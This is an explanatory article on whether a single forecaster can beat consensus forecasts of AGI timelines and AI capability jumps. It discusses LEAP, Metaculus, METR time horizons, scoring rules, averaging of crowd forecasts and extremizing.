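# Can a single forecaster beat the consensus on AI timelines and capability jumps?

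## What is the consensus on AI, and what counts as beating it?

Forecasts about artificial intelligence mostly concern dates or pace. An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated milestone, usually given as probabilities spread over many years. Forecasts of pace concern how high a score on some test will climb by a given month, or whether there will be a capability jump, an advance well above what the earlier trend on the same measure implied. Officials, investors and people choosing a career use such forecasts, but few can weigh the technical arguments themselves. They tend to rely on a consensus forecast, a single figure that stands for many people's views, such as a survey median, a forecasting website's aggregate or a market price.

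A dissenting forecaster is a person or small team whose published forecast differs clearly from the consensus, in either direction. Whether it is ever sensible to trust a dissenter over the consensus depends partly on which consensus is meant, because there are several and they differ widely.

### Whose consensus?

Surveys of experts are the most familiar kind of consensus. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. It combined their answers by averaging the probability curves they implied. These researchers know the technology, but they are not practised forecasters, as the survey team concedes, and nobody scores their predictions afterwards.

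Panels of superforecasters partly fix that. Superforecasters are people whom researchers selected for top accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a recurring survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). According to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the panel has more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters, and both groups answer the same questions.

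Metaculus is a website where anyone can sign up and forecast. Its headline figure, the community prediction, is the median of users' forecasts, with recent ones counting for more. Unlike survey respondents, users build up a public record of scores. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* states that the site is not a prediction market. On a prediction market such as Kalshi, traders buy a contract that pays a dollar if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents roughly corresponds to a 30% probability. Manifold works the same way with play money.

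Ordinary financial prices also imply a forecast. Investors who expected AI to multiply economic growth within a few years would have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, which would push up long-term interest rates. Modest rates would then be some evidence that investors as a group don't expect this soon. Inferring a date from interest rates requires a long chain of assumptions.

### What the forecasts are about

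Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition, so whoever writes a forecasting question has to supply one. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour. No test decides whether AGI has arrived; it counts as having arrived when more than half of the LEAP panel agrees that it exists.

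Metaculus users are instead forecasting when one unified system will be able to do four things. It must hold a two-hour conversation with judges who are trying to expose it as a machine, assemble a complicated scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions, average 90% on a broad knowledge exam, and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems with its top answer. A single demonstration is enough to meet the criteria. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* reproduces these criteria for its own market.

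Neither LEAP's bar for AGI nor Metaculus's is strictly higher. A system without a robot body could meet LEAP's and fail Metaculus's, while one that passed all four Metaculus tests might still fail LEAP's because it was a poor tax lawyer or too expensive to employ. In spring 2026 the median LEAP expert put AGI at 2050, while the Metaculus forecast was September 2032, according to a March copy of the page in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*.

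The LEAP date assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, and the median expert gave that an 80% chance. A single forecaster with those numbers would reach even odds overall only when the conditional curve hit 62.5% (0.5 / 0.8). That happens somewhere between 2050 and 2065, the year by which the curve reaches 75%.

The researcher survey suggests that question wording alone can produce large differences between forecasts. Grace and colleagues asked when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. When they asked about every occupation, which sounds like the same question, the date was 2116. The answer format also mattered. Respondents who named a year for each of several probabilities put the "every task" milestone 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away.

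The consensus also depends on who is asked. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports a median forecast of 2030 for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task, among volunteers who had answered a forecasting survey the year before. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes that group, with some simplification, as junior AI professionals of the kind common in the AI safety community.

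The consensus date also depends partly on the summary statistic. In April 2026, Manifold's traders expected 2036 under the Metaculus criteria, some years later than Metaculus users did. But Manifold displays a mean and Metaculus a median, and a long tail of late dates makes the mean later.

A forecast of AGI in 2030 is therefore radical compared with the LEAP panel's view but ordinary on Metaculus, where the estimate for *When will the first general AI system be devised* was 15 April 2030 in December 2026.

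### Time horizon

Forecasting the pace of AI progress requires a regularly measured quantity, and the most popular is the time horizon published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that an AI completes at a given success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays professionals to do most of them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times for each task. It then runs an AI agent on each task several times and fits a logistic curve that relates the probability of success to the time the task takes a human. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% time horizon is shorter because it requires more reliability.

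The time horizon measures the difficulty of the work, though people often misread it as how long an AI can work alone. AI agents usually finish several times faster than the humans did. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that an AI has an even chance at each two-hour task. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, and among tasks that take humans between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Horizons also vary by domain, and METR (2026) found them to be 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that depend on vision.

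### How to score a forecast

A forecast can be scored by its distance from what happened, even though one outcome can't show whether a forecast of 70% was right or wrong. The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), averaged over questions, and lower is better. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so its best value is zero and it has no lower limit.

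Suppose one forecaster gives an event an 80% chance and another gives it 60%. If it happens, their Brier scores are 0.04 and 0.16, and their log scores are −0.22 and −0.51. If it does not, the bolder forecaster scores worse, with 0.64 against 0.36 on Brier and −1.61 against −0.92 on log.

Both are proper scoring rules, meaning a forecaster does best, on average, by stating the probability they believe. Someone who believes 80% and states 80% can expect a Brier score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Stating 90% to look decisive gives 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.81 = 0.17, which is worse. Some plausible formulas lack this property. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of scoring forecasters by the probability they gave to what happened, where higher is better. If the question is whether a fair die will land on six, a forecaster who says 5% averages 0.80, while an honest one who says 17% averages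 0.72.

The log score penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does. Raising a forecast from 99% to 99.9% for an event that then doesn't happen worsens the log score from −4.6 to −6.9, but the Brier score only from 0.980 to 0.998. A forecaster who makes bold predictions can therefore do reasonably well on the Brier score and very badly on the log score.

Forecasters can also be judged on calibration, which means that events they put at 70% happen about 70% of the time, and so on for every level. Calibration is not enough by itself. If a third of all questions resolve "yes", a person who answers 33% every time is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't show which events are more likely than others.

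### Four things people mean by beating the consensus

The strictest meaning of beating the consensus is scoring better than it on average over many questions, but this standard is also the easiest to fudge. Metaculus publishes a Peer score, the average difference between one forecaster's log score and everyone else's on the same question. A positive Peer score means the forecaster beat the crowd's average member. The community prediction itself has a positive Peer score, because an aggregate is better than most of the forecasters it combines, so the proper test of beating the consensus is a comparison with the aggregate.

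A forecaster can lose that comparison and still be worth listening to, if adding their forecast makes the consensus more accurate. Take two events, both of which happen:

| | Event 1 | Event 2 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd | 90% | 40% | 0.185 |
| Dissenter | 30% | 90% | 0.250 |
| Halfway between them | 60% | 65% | 0.141 |

The dissenter does worse than the crowd, and no better than someone who says 50% to everything. But a forecast halfway between the dissenter's and the crowd's beats both, because the dissenter's large error falls on a different event from the crowd's. By contrast, someone who copies the community prediction will score as well as it does but add nothing to it. This is one reason Metaculus hides the community prediction for a while after many tournament questions open.

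A single correct prediction against the consensus is weak evidence of skill, though reputations rest on such calls. If a hundred people each make a different, unrelated prediction with a 5% chance of coming true, the chance that at least one of them will be right is over 99%. Exaggerated confidence can also make a forecaster look better after a success. On Metaculus' Baseline scale, a forecaster who believes an event is 80% likely but announces 99% earns 99 points instead of 68 if it happens, and loses 564 instead of 132 if it doesn't. If the event really is 80% likely, the exaggeration turns an expected gain of 28 points into an expected loss of 34, but an audience that sees only the success won't see that.

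Making money is a separate test of beating the consensus. A trader who thinks a 40-cent contract is worth 50 cents expects to gain 10 cents, but fees reduce that gain, and so does having the money tied up if the contract settles in 2035. An investor in shares must also predict which companies will profit. People with no special insight can make money too, if they happen to hold AI shares through a boom.

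### Why AI timelines seldom get a score

All of this works best with many questions that resolve quickly, and timelines offer few. Anthony (2020) posted the "weakly general AI" question on Metaculus, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, in January 2020. It sets an easier milestone than the one above, and its scheduled closing date is 1 January 2200. Some 1,800 forecasters have answered it in nearly seven years, but it has not resolved, so none of them can be scored on it. On 26 October 2026 Metaculus showed a median of September 2027, and the range around that median started at 23 September 2026, a date already past. Apparently, a fair number of forecasters think the milestone may have been reached even though the question is unresolved.

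A year without AGI is only weak evidence about which forecaster is better. Suppose one forecaster gives a 10% chance to AGI arriving in a given year and another gives 2%. If it doesn't arrive, their log scores for that year are −0.105 and −0.020, and the evidence favours the second forecaster by odds of about 1.09 to 1. Eight such years would bring the odds to about two to one. If AGI did arrive, that year alone would favour the first forecaster by five to one.

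Shorter-term questions, on benchmark scores or company revenue, resolve often enough to help, but their outcomes move together. If AI progress is fast for a year, most of them come out high, and everyone who forecast high looks skilled. Thirty questions whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 carry about as much information as two independent ones. Metaculus allows for this in its tournaments by giving less weight to questions that are closely correlated with others.

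Definitions also vary. The text that Manifold copied requires at least 75% on every part of the knowledge exam as well as the 90% average, but the March 2026 copy of the Metaculus page requires only the average. A footnote in the 2026 LEAP write-up describes AGI as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which differs from the definition in the main text. Dissenters also change what they are forecasting. The AI Futures Project, the small group behind the fast-moving scenario *AI 2027*, announced in 2026 that its future forecasts would assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowdown. Some of its members had already been assuming this, although its documentation had implied the opposite, so its earlier dates are hard to compare with anyone else's.

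Measured quantities are only somewhat steadier. METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). A few weeks later it corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered its estimates of recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% (METR, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, 2026). Since May 2026 it has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A forecast for a recent model that looked 15% too low in February may have looked about right in March because of the correction alone.

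When a question cannot be settled as written, Metaculus resolves it as ambiguous or annuls it, and nobody receives a score. Metaculus acknowledges in its guidance that good questions get harder to write the further ahead the events are. The long-range forecasts that dissenters care most about are therefore the most likely to go unscored.

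## Why is the average of many forecasts hard to beat?

The average of many forecasts is usually more accurate than most of the individual forecasts, even when few of the forecasters are experts. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) recounts how the statistician Francis Galton examined 787 guesses of an ox's weight from a county fair competition in 1906. The middle guess was within nine pounds of the truth, an error of less than 1%. Part of the explanation is arithmetic that holds for any group of forecasters, and the rest depends on how much their errors have in common.

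### The crowd and its average member

Call the truth T, one person's forecast x, and the mean of everyone's forecasts M. The person's error, x − T, is the gap between the person and the crowd, x − M, plus the crowd's own error, M − T. Squaring it gives:

(x − T)² = (x − M)² + (M − T)² + 2(x − M)(M − T)

Now average this over everyone. Because M is the mean, the gaps x − M add up to zero and the last term disappears. Rearranging what remains gives:

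crowd's squared error = average individual squared error − variance of the forecasts

Suppose the truth is 100 and three people forecast 70, 90 and 110. Their squared errors are 900, 100 and 100, which average 366.7. The mean forecast is 90, and the three forecasts' squared distances from it are 400, 0 and 400, which average 266.7. The difference between the two averages is 100, which is the squared error of the mean forecast.

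Because variance is never negative, the mean's squared error can't exceed the average squared error of its contributors, and it is lower whenever any two of them disagree. This holds even if the forecasters are neither skilled nor independent. But the average contributor is easy to beat. In the example, the people who said 90 and 110 missed by as much as the mean did.

The Brier score is also a squared error, so the identity applies to probabilities too. It explains why the halfway forecast in the earlier table of two events beat both the crowd and the dissenter. Their Brier scores averaged 0.218, and subtracting 0.076 for their disagreement gives the halfway forecast's score of about 0.141.

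Metaculus and the LEAP panel both report medians. Unlike the mean, a median can have a larger squared error than its forecasters have on average. If the truth is 100 and three people say 80, 80 and 100, the median is 80 and its squared error is 400, while the average of their squared errors is about 267. But a few extreme forecasts have little effect on a median. Wang and colleagues found little agreement among researchers about whether the mean or the median is more accurate.

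According to *When is a crowd wise?* (2014), the measure of error also matters. If three people forecast 70, 80 and 90 and the truth is 100, the mean forecast is off by 20, and the individual forecasts are also off by 20 on average. When error is measured as distance from the truth, averaging helps only if some forecasts are too high and others too low.

Many people underestimate the benefit of averaging. For *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (2012), Mannes, Soll and Larrick told 96 adults about a five-member committee that forecast film attendance. The five members' forecasts missed by an average of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 people, respectively. When asked how far the committee's average forecast would typically miss, 67 of the 96 said 30, which is correct only if all five members always err in the same direction.

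### One question and many questions

*Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale* puts the crowd's answer to a single question at about the 65th percentile of individual answers, so roughly a third of people do better. But those people change from question to question. The crowd rarely gives the best answer, but it also rarely gives a terrible one, so over many questions it does better than nearly everyone.

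Mannes and colleagues describe eleven economists on a Wall Street Journal panel who forecast the interest rate on three-month US Treasury bills in all 24 half-yearly surveys from 1994 to 2005. Using the average of the eleven forecasts in every survey produced a smaller error than eight of the economists achieved.

Knowing which three to follow was the hard part. The researchers paid 80 students according to the accuracy of the economists they chose, and showed them each economist's record so far. Half of the students could choose only between one economist and the average of all eleven, and they picked a single economist 80% of the time. Only 16 of the 80 students did better than they would have by always choosing the average. Following a single economist is risky. Sung Won Sohn, for example, was the most accurate of about 50 economists on the Journal's panel in the second half of 2005, but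 in the next half-year he ranked 34th on economic growth and 32nd on inflation.

### Why a bigger crowd soon stops helping

Averaging removes only the errors that differ from person to person. Suppose each forecast is right on average but has error variance s², and any two people's errors have correlation r. The variance of the mean of n forecasts is the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, divided by n²:

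[ns² + n(n − 1)rs²] / n² = s²(r + (1 − r)/n)

As n grows, the second term approaches zero and the first stays at r. The table shows the error variance of the average as a share of a single forecaster's.

| Correlation between errors | 10 people | 100 people | Unlimited people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 19% | 10.9% | 10% |
| 0.3 | 37% | 30.7% | 30% |
| 0.6 | 64% | 60.4% | 60% |

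If forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.6, the average of 100 forecasts still has about 60% of one person's error variance, which makes it less accurate than the average of two people whose errors are unrelated. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) calls the upper bounds on what dependent sources can provide "remarkably low". Averaging also doesn't remove a bias that everyone shares, such as always guessing too late.

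In practice, the gains from averaging more guesses shrink quickly. Jack Soll asks his students at Duke University how many dollars' worth of nickels fit in a 1.5-litre water bottle. According to the Fuqua School of Business's *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, one student's guess is typically off by $45, the average of two guesses by $35, and the average of three by $30. Going from 10 students to 50 helps about as much as going from one to two.

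The pattern is similar on Metaculus. Dillon (2021), in *How does forecast quantity impact forecast quality on Metaculus?*, followed 163 yes-or-no questions as they attracted more forecasters. The Brier score of the community prediction fell from 0.236 with two forecasters to 0.197 with eight, and then only to 0.179 with 32. Later forecasters may have had newer information, so these gains may overstate the effect of crowd size.

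Language models are an extreme case of shared error. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) asked 15 fairly small models to estimate quantities that are hard to look up. Averaging 30 answers from the same model improved accuracy by a median of 1.7% over a single answer. If the errors had been unbiased and independent, the gain would have been 74–79%. Letting the models debate nearly eliminated their disagreement but did not change their shared error.

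Models from different companies make similar errors, so switching between them adds only limited independence. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 resolved Metaculus questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. By the formula above, the three together are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. If Metaculus users all consulted these models, their own errors might converge too. Spiro detected no such effect in 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT launched, but the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated.

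Some of that 0.77 is probably bad luck common to all three models. If an event has a 20% chance and happens anyway, everyone who forecast 20% is off by 0.8 in the same direction, even though none of them made a mistake. Shared error therefore includes both events nobody could have foreseen and assumptions everyone got wrong, and a better forecaster can improve only on the assumptions.

Crowds can reduce their shared assumptions by including people who think differently. *Enhancing the Wisdom of the Crowd With Cognitive-Process Diversity* compares people who judged sports matches analytically with people who used intuition, measuring their forecasts against the probabilities implied by betting odds. A crowd of ten analytical judges missed by an average of 16.2 points, and a crowd of ten intuitive judges by 14.7. A mixed crowd of two missed by 13.9, although its members were no better individually.

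### The forecast combination puzzle

Since some forecasters are better than others, giving the better ones more weight should improve the average. In 1969, Bates and Granger derived the best weights from the variances of the forecasters' errors and the correlations between them. But when researchers estimate these weights from past data, the simple average often does as well or better. Clemen asked why the simple average was so robust in his 1989 review, and in 2004 Stock and Watson called this the forecast combination puzzle.

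In *Combining expert forecasts* (2013), Genre, Kenny and colleagues used the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters to test whether other ways of combining forecasts could beat the simple average. The methods included weights based on past performance and statistically optimal weights. Few of them beat the simple average for economic growth and unemployment. The evidence of improvement was stronger for inflation, but *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) notes that the gains became unclear when the data included a financial crisis.

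The usual explanation is that errors in estimating the weights add more error to the forecast than better weights would remove. Suppose two forecasters are equally good and their errors are unrelated, each with a variance of 1. Equal weights give an average with an error variance of 0.5. If one of them has had a lucky run and receives 80% of the weight, the variance is 0.68, which is 36% higher. With 50 forecasters, the weights depend on 50 variances and 1,225 correlations, and a quarterly survey provides only 40 results in ten years to estimate them.

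A forecaster's past record can also mislead because a method that worked in a stable period may fail in a crisis. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend the simple average when there is little historical data or when the process behind the data has changed.

The average is also hard to beat because forecasters share some of their errors. Elliott (2011) pointed out in *Forecast Combination when Outcomes are Difficult to Predict* that an error common to all forecasters remains in the combined forecast under any weights that add up to one, so better weights can reduce only the rest of the error. For example, if two forecasters' separate errors have variances of 1 and 4, the best weights, 80% and 20%, give a combined variance of 0.8, while equal weights give 1.25, which is 56% worse. If both forecasters also share an error with a variance of 20, the totals become 20.8 and 21.25, and equal weights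 are only about 2% worse.

### Small crowds of proven forecasters

A compromise is to rank forecasters by past accuracy and average only the top few. This requires finding several good forecasters, not the single best one, and their errors can still partly cancel. Mannes and colleagues tested this on 40 sets of laboratory estimates and about 28,000 forecasts of six US economic indicators from 1969 to 2009. They compared following the person with the best record, averaging everyone, and averaging a small crowd of two to ten. The table gives each strategy's error relative to the average person's, so lower is better.

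| Strategy | Laboratory estimates | Economic forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Average of everyone | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| Best person last time | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Best person over the whole record | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Small crowd, chosen on last time | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Small crowd, chosen on whole record | 0.58 | 0.76 |

In both kinds of data, following one person was less accurate than averaging everyone, however the researchers chose that person. Small crowds were about as accurate as the full crowd or slightly more accurate. For the economists, a small crowd's error was at best about 6% smaller than the whole panel's.

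"The Wisdom of Select Crowds" (2014) covers 90 data sets and recommends a "select crowd" of about five knowledgeable judges. Soll, who co-wrote it, adds that in the US survey of economists, the average of the ten forecasters with the best records over the previous five quarters beat the full panel's average, and adding more forecasters made it worse. Goldstein, McAfee and Suri found something similar in fantasy soccer, where participants assemble imaginary teams of real players. A small group chosen on past results went on to beat the larger crowd.

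### The best forecasters on Metaculus against the rest

In 2023, a Metaculus employee tested whether small crowds would do as well on the platform. The analysis covered 1,033 resolved yes-or-no questions with at least 50 forecasters each. For each question, the analyst ranked users by a reputation score based only on their performance before the question opened, then split them into the "best" (the top 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 or 30) and the "rest" (everyone else). The analyst calculated a community prediction for each group using the usual recency-weighted median and compared the groups' average Brier scores, then repeated the comparison on questions with at least 100 forecasters, at least 150, and so on up to 600.

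The best forecasters never clearly beat the full community prediction, whatever the size of their group. On questions with at least 100 forecasters, they did worse than it on average. How they compared with the rest depended on the numbers:

| Size of the "best" group | Result against everyone else |
|---|---|
| 5 | Worse on average |
| 10 | Better on questions with few forecasters, worse on questions with many |
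| 20 or more | Reliably better, but only on questions with fewer than about 200 forecasters |
| Any size | Never better on average on questions with more than 200 forecasters |

Reputation did carry some information. Randomly chosen groups did much worse than the best groups of the same size, and removing the best forecasters always made the community prediction less accurate. More surprisingly, removing the users with the lowest reputations also made it slightly worse. New users start with a slightly negative score, so this may have removed more newcomers than bad forecasters.

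Most of the time, a separate in-house aggregate called the Metaculus Prediction did best. It gives more weight to people with good records without discarding anyone, and it extremizes the result, pushing it towards 0 or 1. Because it makes both adjustments, we can't tell from the comparison how much the weights contributed. But the comparison does show that the combination puzzle is a tendency with exceptions, and that a platform with many past questions can sometimes use them to improve its aggregate.

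Recency weighting is the main reason to be cautious about the finding that the best forecasters did worse than the crowd. The analysis scored forecasts over a question's whole life, which can last years. In a crowd of 200, somebody usually updates soon after news breaks, whereas a group of ten may contain several people who forecast once and never came back. A commenter suggested that stale forecasts might explain the whole result. The analyst guessed that they explained a sizable part but couldn't say how much. The economists in the US survey all forecast on the same schedule, which may be why small crowds did better there. The Metaculus result also covers only yes-or-no questions, of which only 175 had at least 200 forecasters and 27 had at least 600.

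### When one person can beat the average

The more correlated forecasters' errors are, the easier it is for a lone forecaster to beat their average. If errors are unrelated, beating the average of 100 people requires a typical error less than a tenth of theirs. If the correlation is 0.6, a typical error 23% smaller than theirs is enough.

Professional economists seem to be close to the second case. The average of the whole panel's forecasts had 0.79 times the error of the average member, which is roughly what the formula predicts for a correlation of 0.6. An economist who was reliably a quarter better than colleagues would have beaten the panel, but past results didn't identify one. The economists with the best records at the time were only 10–15% better than average on their next forecast.

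The formula also shows how much a forecaster who is less accurate than the crowd can still improve its forecast. Suppose the errors of a very large crowd's members have a correlation of 0.6, and one more forecaster is as accurate as a typical member but makes errors unrelated to theirs. That forecaster's error variance is s² and the crowd's is 0.6s², but the average of the two forecasts has an error variance of 0.4s², a third less than the crowd's. Adding another member whose errors have the usual correlation would barely help. Completely unrelated errors are unrealistic, because unforeseeable surprises affect everyone's forecasts. A forecaster can come closest by rejecting an assumption that the others share, for reasons that turn out to be good.

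An aggregate that contains month-old forecasts can also lag behind the news. Someone who updates the same day may then beat it without any special insight, but only until the other forecasters update too.

Forecasts of AGI probably contain a lot of shared error. The LEAP and Metaculus dates are about two decades apart, and different definitions are unlikely to explain the whole gap. At least one group is probably wrong by many years, and recruiting more people like its current members wouldn't fix that. A dissenter therefore has more room to beat the average than if forecasters' errors were unrelated, but we can't yet tell from past scores which dissenter to trust.

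## When is a forecast more extreme than the average better?

An average always lies between the lowest and highest forecasts, but the best estimate sometimes lies outside that range. Suppose five doctors each run a different test on the same patient, and each puts the chance of infection at 70%. A sixth doctor who saw all five results would be more confident than 70%, because five separate tests point the same way. If the five doctors had all read the same test result, 70% would be right. Extremizing means moving an averaged probability closer to 0 or 1 because the forecasters hold different evidence.

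### Why averages come out too timid

Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) argue in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* that average forecasts are too close to 50% partly because of noise near the ends of the probability scale. If an event's true probability is 95%, a forecaster can overshoot by at most five percentage points but undershoot by far more. Forecasts of 99%, 95% and 80%, for example, average about 91%.

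The median of those three forecasts is 95%, so it avoids the problem. Averaging on the log-odds scale mostly avoids it too. The log-odds of a probability p are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), so 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 1.39, 95% becomes 2.94 and 99% becomes 4.60. This scale has no upper or lower limit for errors to bunch up against. The three forecasts average 2.98, which converts back to 95%.

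The rest of the excess caution comes from forecasters sensibly allowing for what they don't know. Someone with one piece of evidence gives a forecast fairly near the middle. Averaging many such forecasts keeps that caution, even though the group as a whole knows more than any member. Baron and colleagues point out that this affects the mean, the median and the average log-odds alike, so switching to a better kind of average can't fix it.

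This fits the results of *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, by Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues. In data from geopolitical forecasting tournaments, simple averaging helped almost entirely by reducing noise, while more complex methods also extracted information spread across the forecasters.

### The calculation

To extremize, convert each forecast to log-odds, average them, multiply the average by a factor a, and convert the result L back to a probability:

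L = a × (average log-odds)

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−L))

Five forecasters who all say 70% have average log-odds of 0.847. With a = 2.5, L is 2.118 and the combined forecast is 89%.

The right value of a depends on how much of the forecasters' evidence overlaps. Suppose all five would have said 50% before seeing any evidence. If they then saw the same evidence, their shared 70% is already right and a should be 1. If each saw unrelated evidence, Bayes' rule requires adding their log-odds, which is the same as setting a to 5 and gives 98.6%. Setting a to 2.5 treats the five as if they had two and a half separate pieces of evidence between them. Someone who sees only the five numbers can't tell which case applies.

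### What the theory proves

In the simplest example in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021), a coin lands heads some unknown share of the time, with every share equally likely. Two experts each see a different flip. An expert who sees heads should estimate the share at 2/3. If both see heads, the average of their estimates is also 2/3, but someone who knew about both flips would estimate 3/4. Putting the forecast 1.5 times as far from the starting estimate of 1/2 as the average is gives 3/4.

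In general, they compare a combined estimate with that of an imaginary observer who has all the experts' evidence and knows how it fits together. The measure is how much of the observer's improvement over the starting estimate, or prior, the combined estimate is sure to capture in the worst case:

| Method | Two experts | Five experts |
|---|---|---|
| Pick one expert at random | 50% | 20% |
| Average the experts | 71% | 34% |
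| Average, then move away from the prior | 76% | 41% |

The best factor for the last row is 1.29 with two experts and 1.53 with five, and it approaches √3, or about 1.73, as the number of experts grows. It is a compromise between cases where the experts' evidence is unrelated, which need a much larger factor, and cases where they all know the same things, which need no adjustment. If the prior is unknown, no method can do much better than plain averaging.

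The guarantee holds only if the pieces of evidence are substitutes, meaning roughly that each new piece adds less the more one already has. They are not substitutes if, for example, two people each see one of two hidden coins and have to forecast whether the coins match. Each has to say 50%, although together they know the answer. Multiplying the log-odds of their average forecast by any factor doesn't help, because the log-odds of 50% are zero.

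The proof is about estimates of quantities, so applying its factor to log-odds is an extrapolation. Sevilla (2021) does this in *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* and tests it. With five forecasters at 70%, the factor of 1.53 gives about 79%, compared with 89% for a = 2.5. Neyman replied that the right factor should ultimately come from data. He also suspected that the more closely forecasters agree, the less one should extremize, because close agreement suggests that they know the same things.

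### How much it helps in practice

In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (2014), Satopää, Baron and colleagues tested a formula with one adjustable parameter, the extremizing factor, on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 people. The formula beat several widely used ways of combining forecasts. According to Sevilla, their confidence interval for the best factor includes 1.73.

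Sevilla's own test covers 899 resolved yes-or-no questions on Metaculus. All the aggregates below give recent forecasts more weight:

| Aggregate | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| Mean probability | 0.122 | −0.392 |
| Mean log-odds | 0.116 | −0.370 |
| Mean log-odds, factor 1.55 | 0.111 | −0.350 |
| Neyman and Roughgarden's factor, away from 50% | 0.111 | −0.351 |
| Neyman and Roughgarden's factor, away from 36% | 0.106 | −0.340 |

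Sevilla chose 1.55 because it scored best on these same questions, so its score looks better here than it would on new ones. The fourth row is more persuasive because its factor came from theory and did as well without any fitting. The last row uses the share of the questions that resolved "yes", which nobody knew in advance, although Sevilla found that this share had been fairly stable over time. The improvements are modest. The mean log-odds had a Brier score of 0.130 without recency weights. Weighting by recency improved it by 0.014, and extremizing improved it by another 0.005.

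Making AI forecasts more extreme by the same factor improved accuracy in one study and slightly reduced it in another. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, averaged ten forecasts per question from language-model agents, then multiplied the log-odds by √3, which lowered the Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076. They attributed the gain to language models' tendency to hedge towards 50%, so the adjustment was correcting that tendency and probably not pooling separate evidence. They also tried a range of factors on human superforecasters' predictions, and the best in hindsight was 1.72, close to √3. But in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), the √3 adjustment raised the Brier score of another set of language-model forecasts from 0.1517 to 0.1542.

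A short track record can make extremizing look better than it is, just as a single success can make an overconfident forecaster look skilled. If a crowd correctly gives each of ten unrelated events a 90% chance, there is a 35% chance that all ten happen, and changing every 90% to 95% then looks like an improvement. If even one of the ten doesn't happen, the change makes the overall Brier score worse.

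### Which direction is extreme?

Extremizing usually means moving a forecast away from 50%, but in the theory it means moving it away from the prior, and these can be in opposite directions. Suppose events of some kind happen 10% of the time, and several forecasters, each with some separate evidence that this event is more likely than usual, say 30%. Moving their forecast away from 50% by a factor of 1.73 gives 19%, which discards some of what they learned. Moving it away from 10% by the same factor gives 54%.

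In *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017) call adjustments that make an average less extreme "anti-extremizing". Moving from 30% to 54% is anti-extremizing by the everyday definition, even though it follows from the same reasoning that usually justifies extremizing.

For AI timelines, it's hard to say what the prior should be. If a panel gives AGI a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2070, pushing each figure away from 50% with a = 2.5 gives 0.4%, 50% and 99.6%. The median date stays at 2045, but the range around it shrinks drastically. The adjusted forecast gives about a 99% chance that AGI will arrive between 2030 and 2070, and hardly anyone's evidence supports that much confidence.

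A timeline also divides the future into more than two possibilities, and averaging log-odds works badly in that case. The post *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an example with three outcomes, exactly one of which must happen, and three experts who each give a different outcome 50% and the other two 25%. Averaging the log-odds gives each outcome 32.5%. The total, 97.5%, is only slightly too low, but extremizing away from 50% with a factor of √3 lowers each figure to 22% and the total to 66%. Averaging the probabilities gives each outcome a third, for a total of 100%.

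One could also extremize the date itself. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (Satopää and Ungar, 2015) shows that averages of quantities, like averages of probabilities, need to be moved away from the prior mean. If a panel's average date is 2050 and the prior was 2060, multiplying the distance from the prior by 1.5 moves the date to 2045. If the prior was 2040, the same factor moves it to 2055. People who expect short timelines and people who expect long ones could therefore both cite the theory, and their disagreement would be about the prior.

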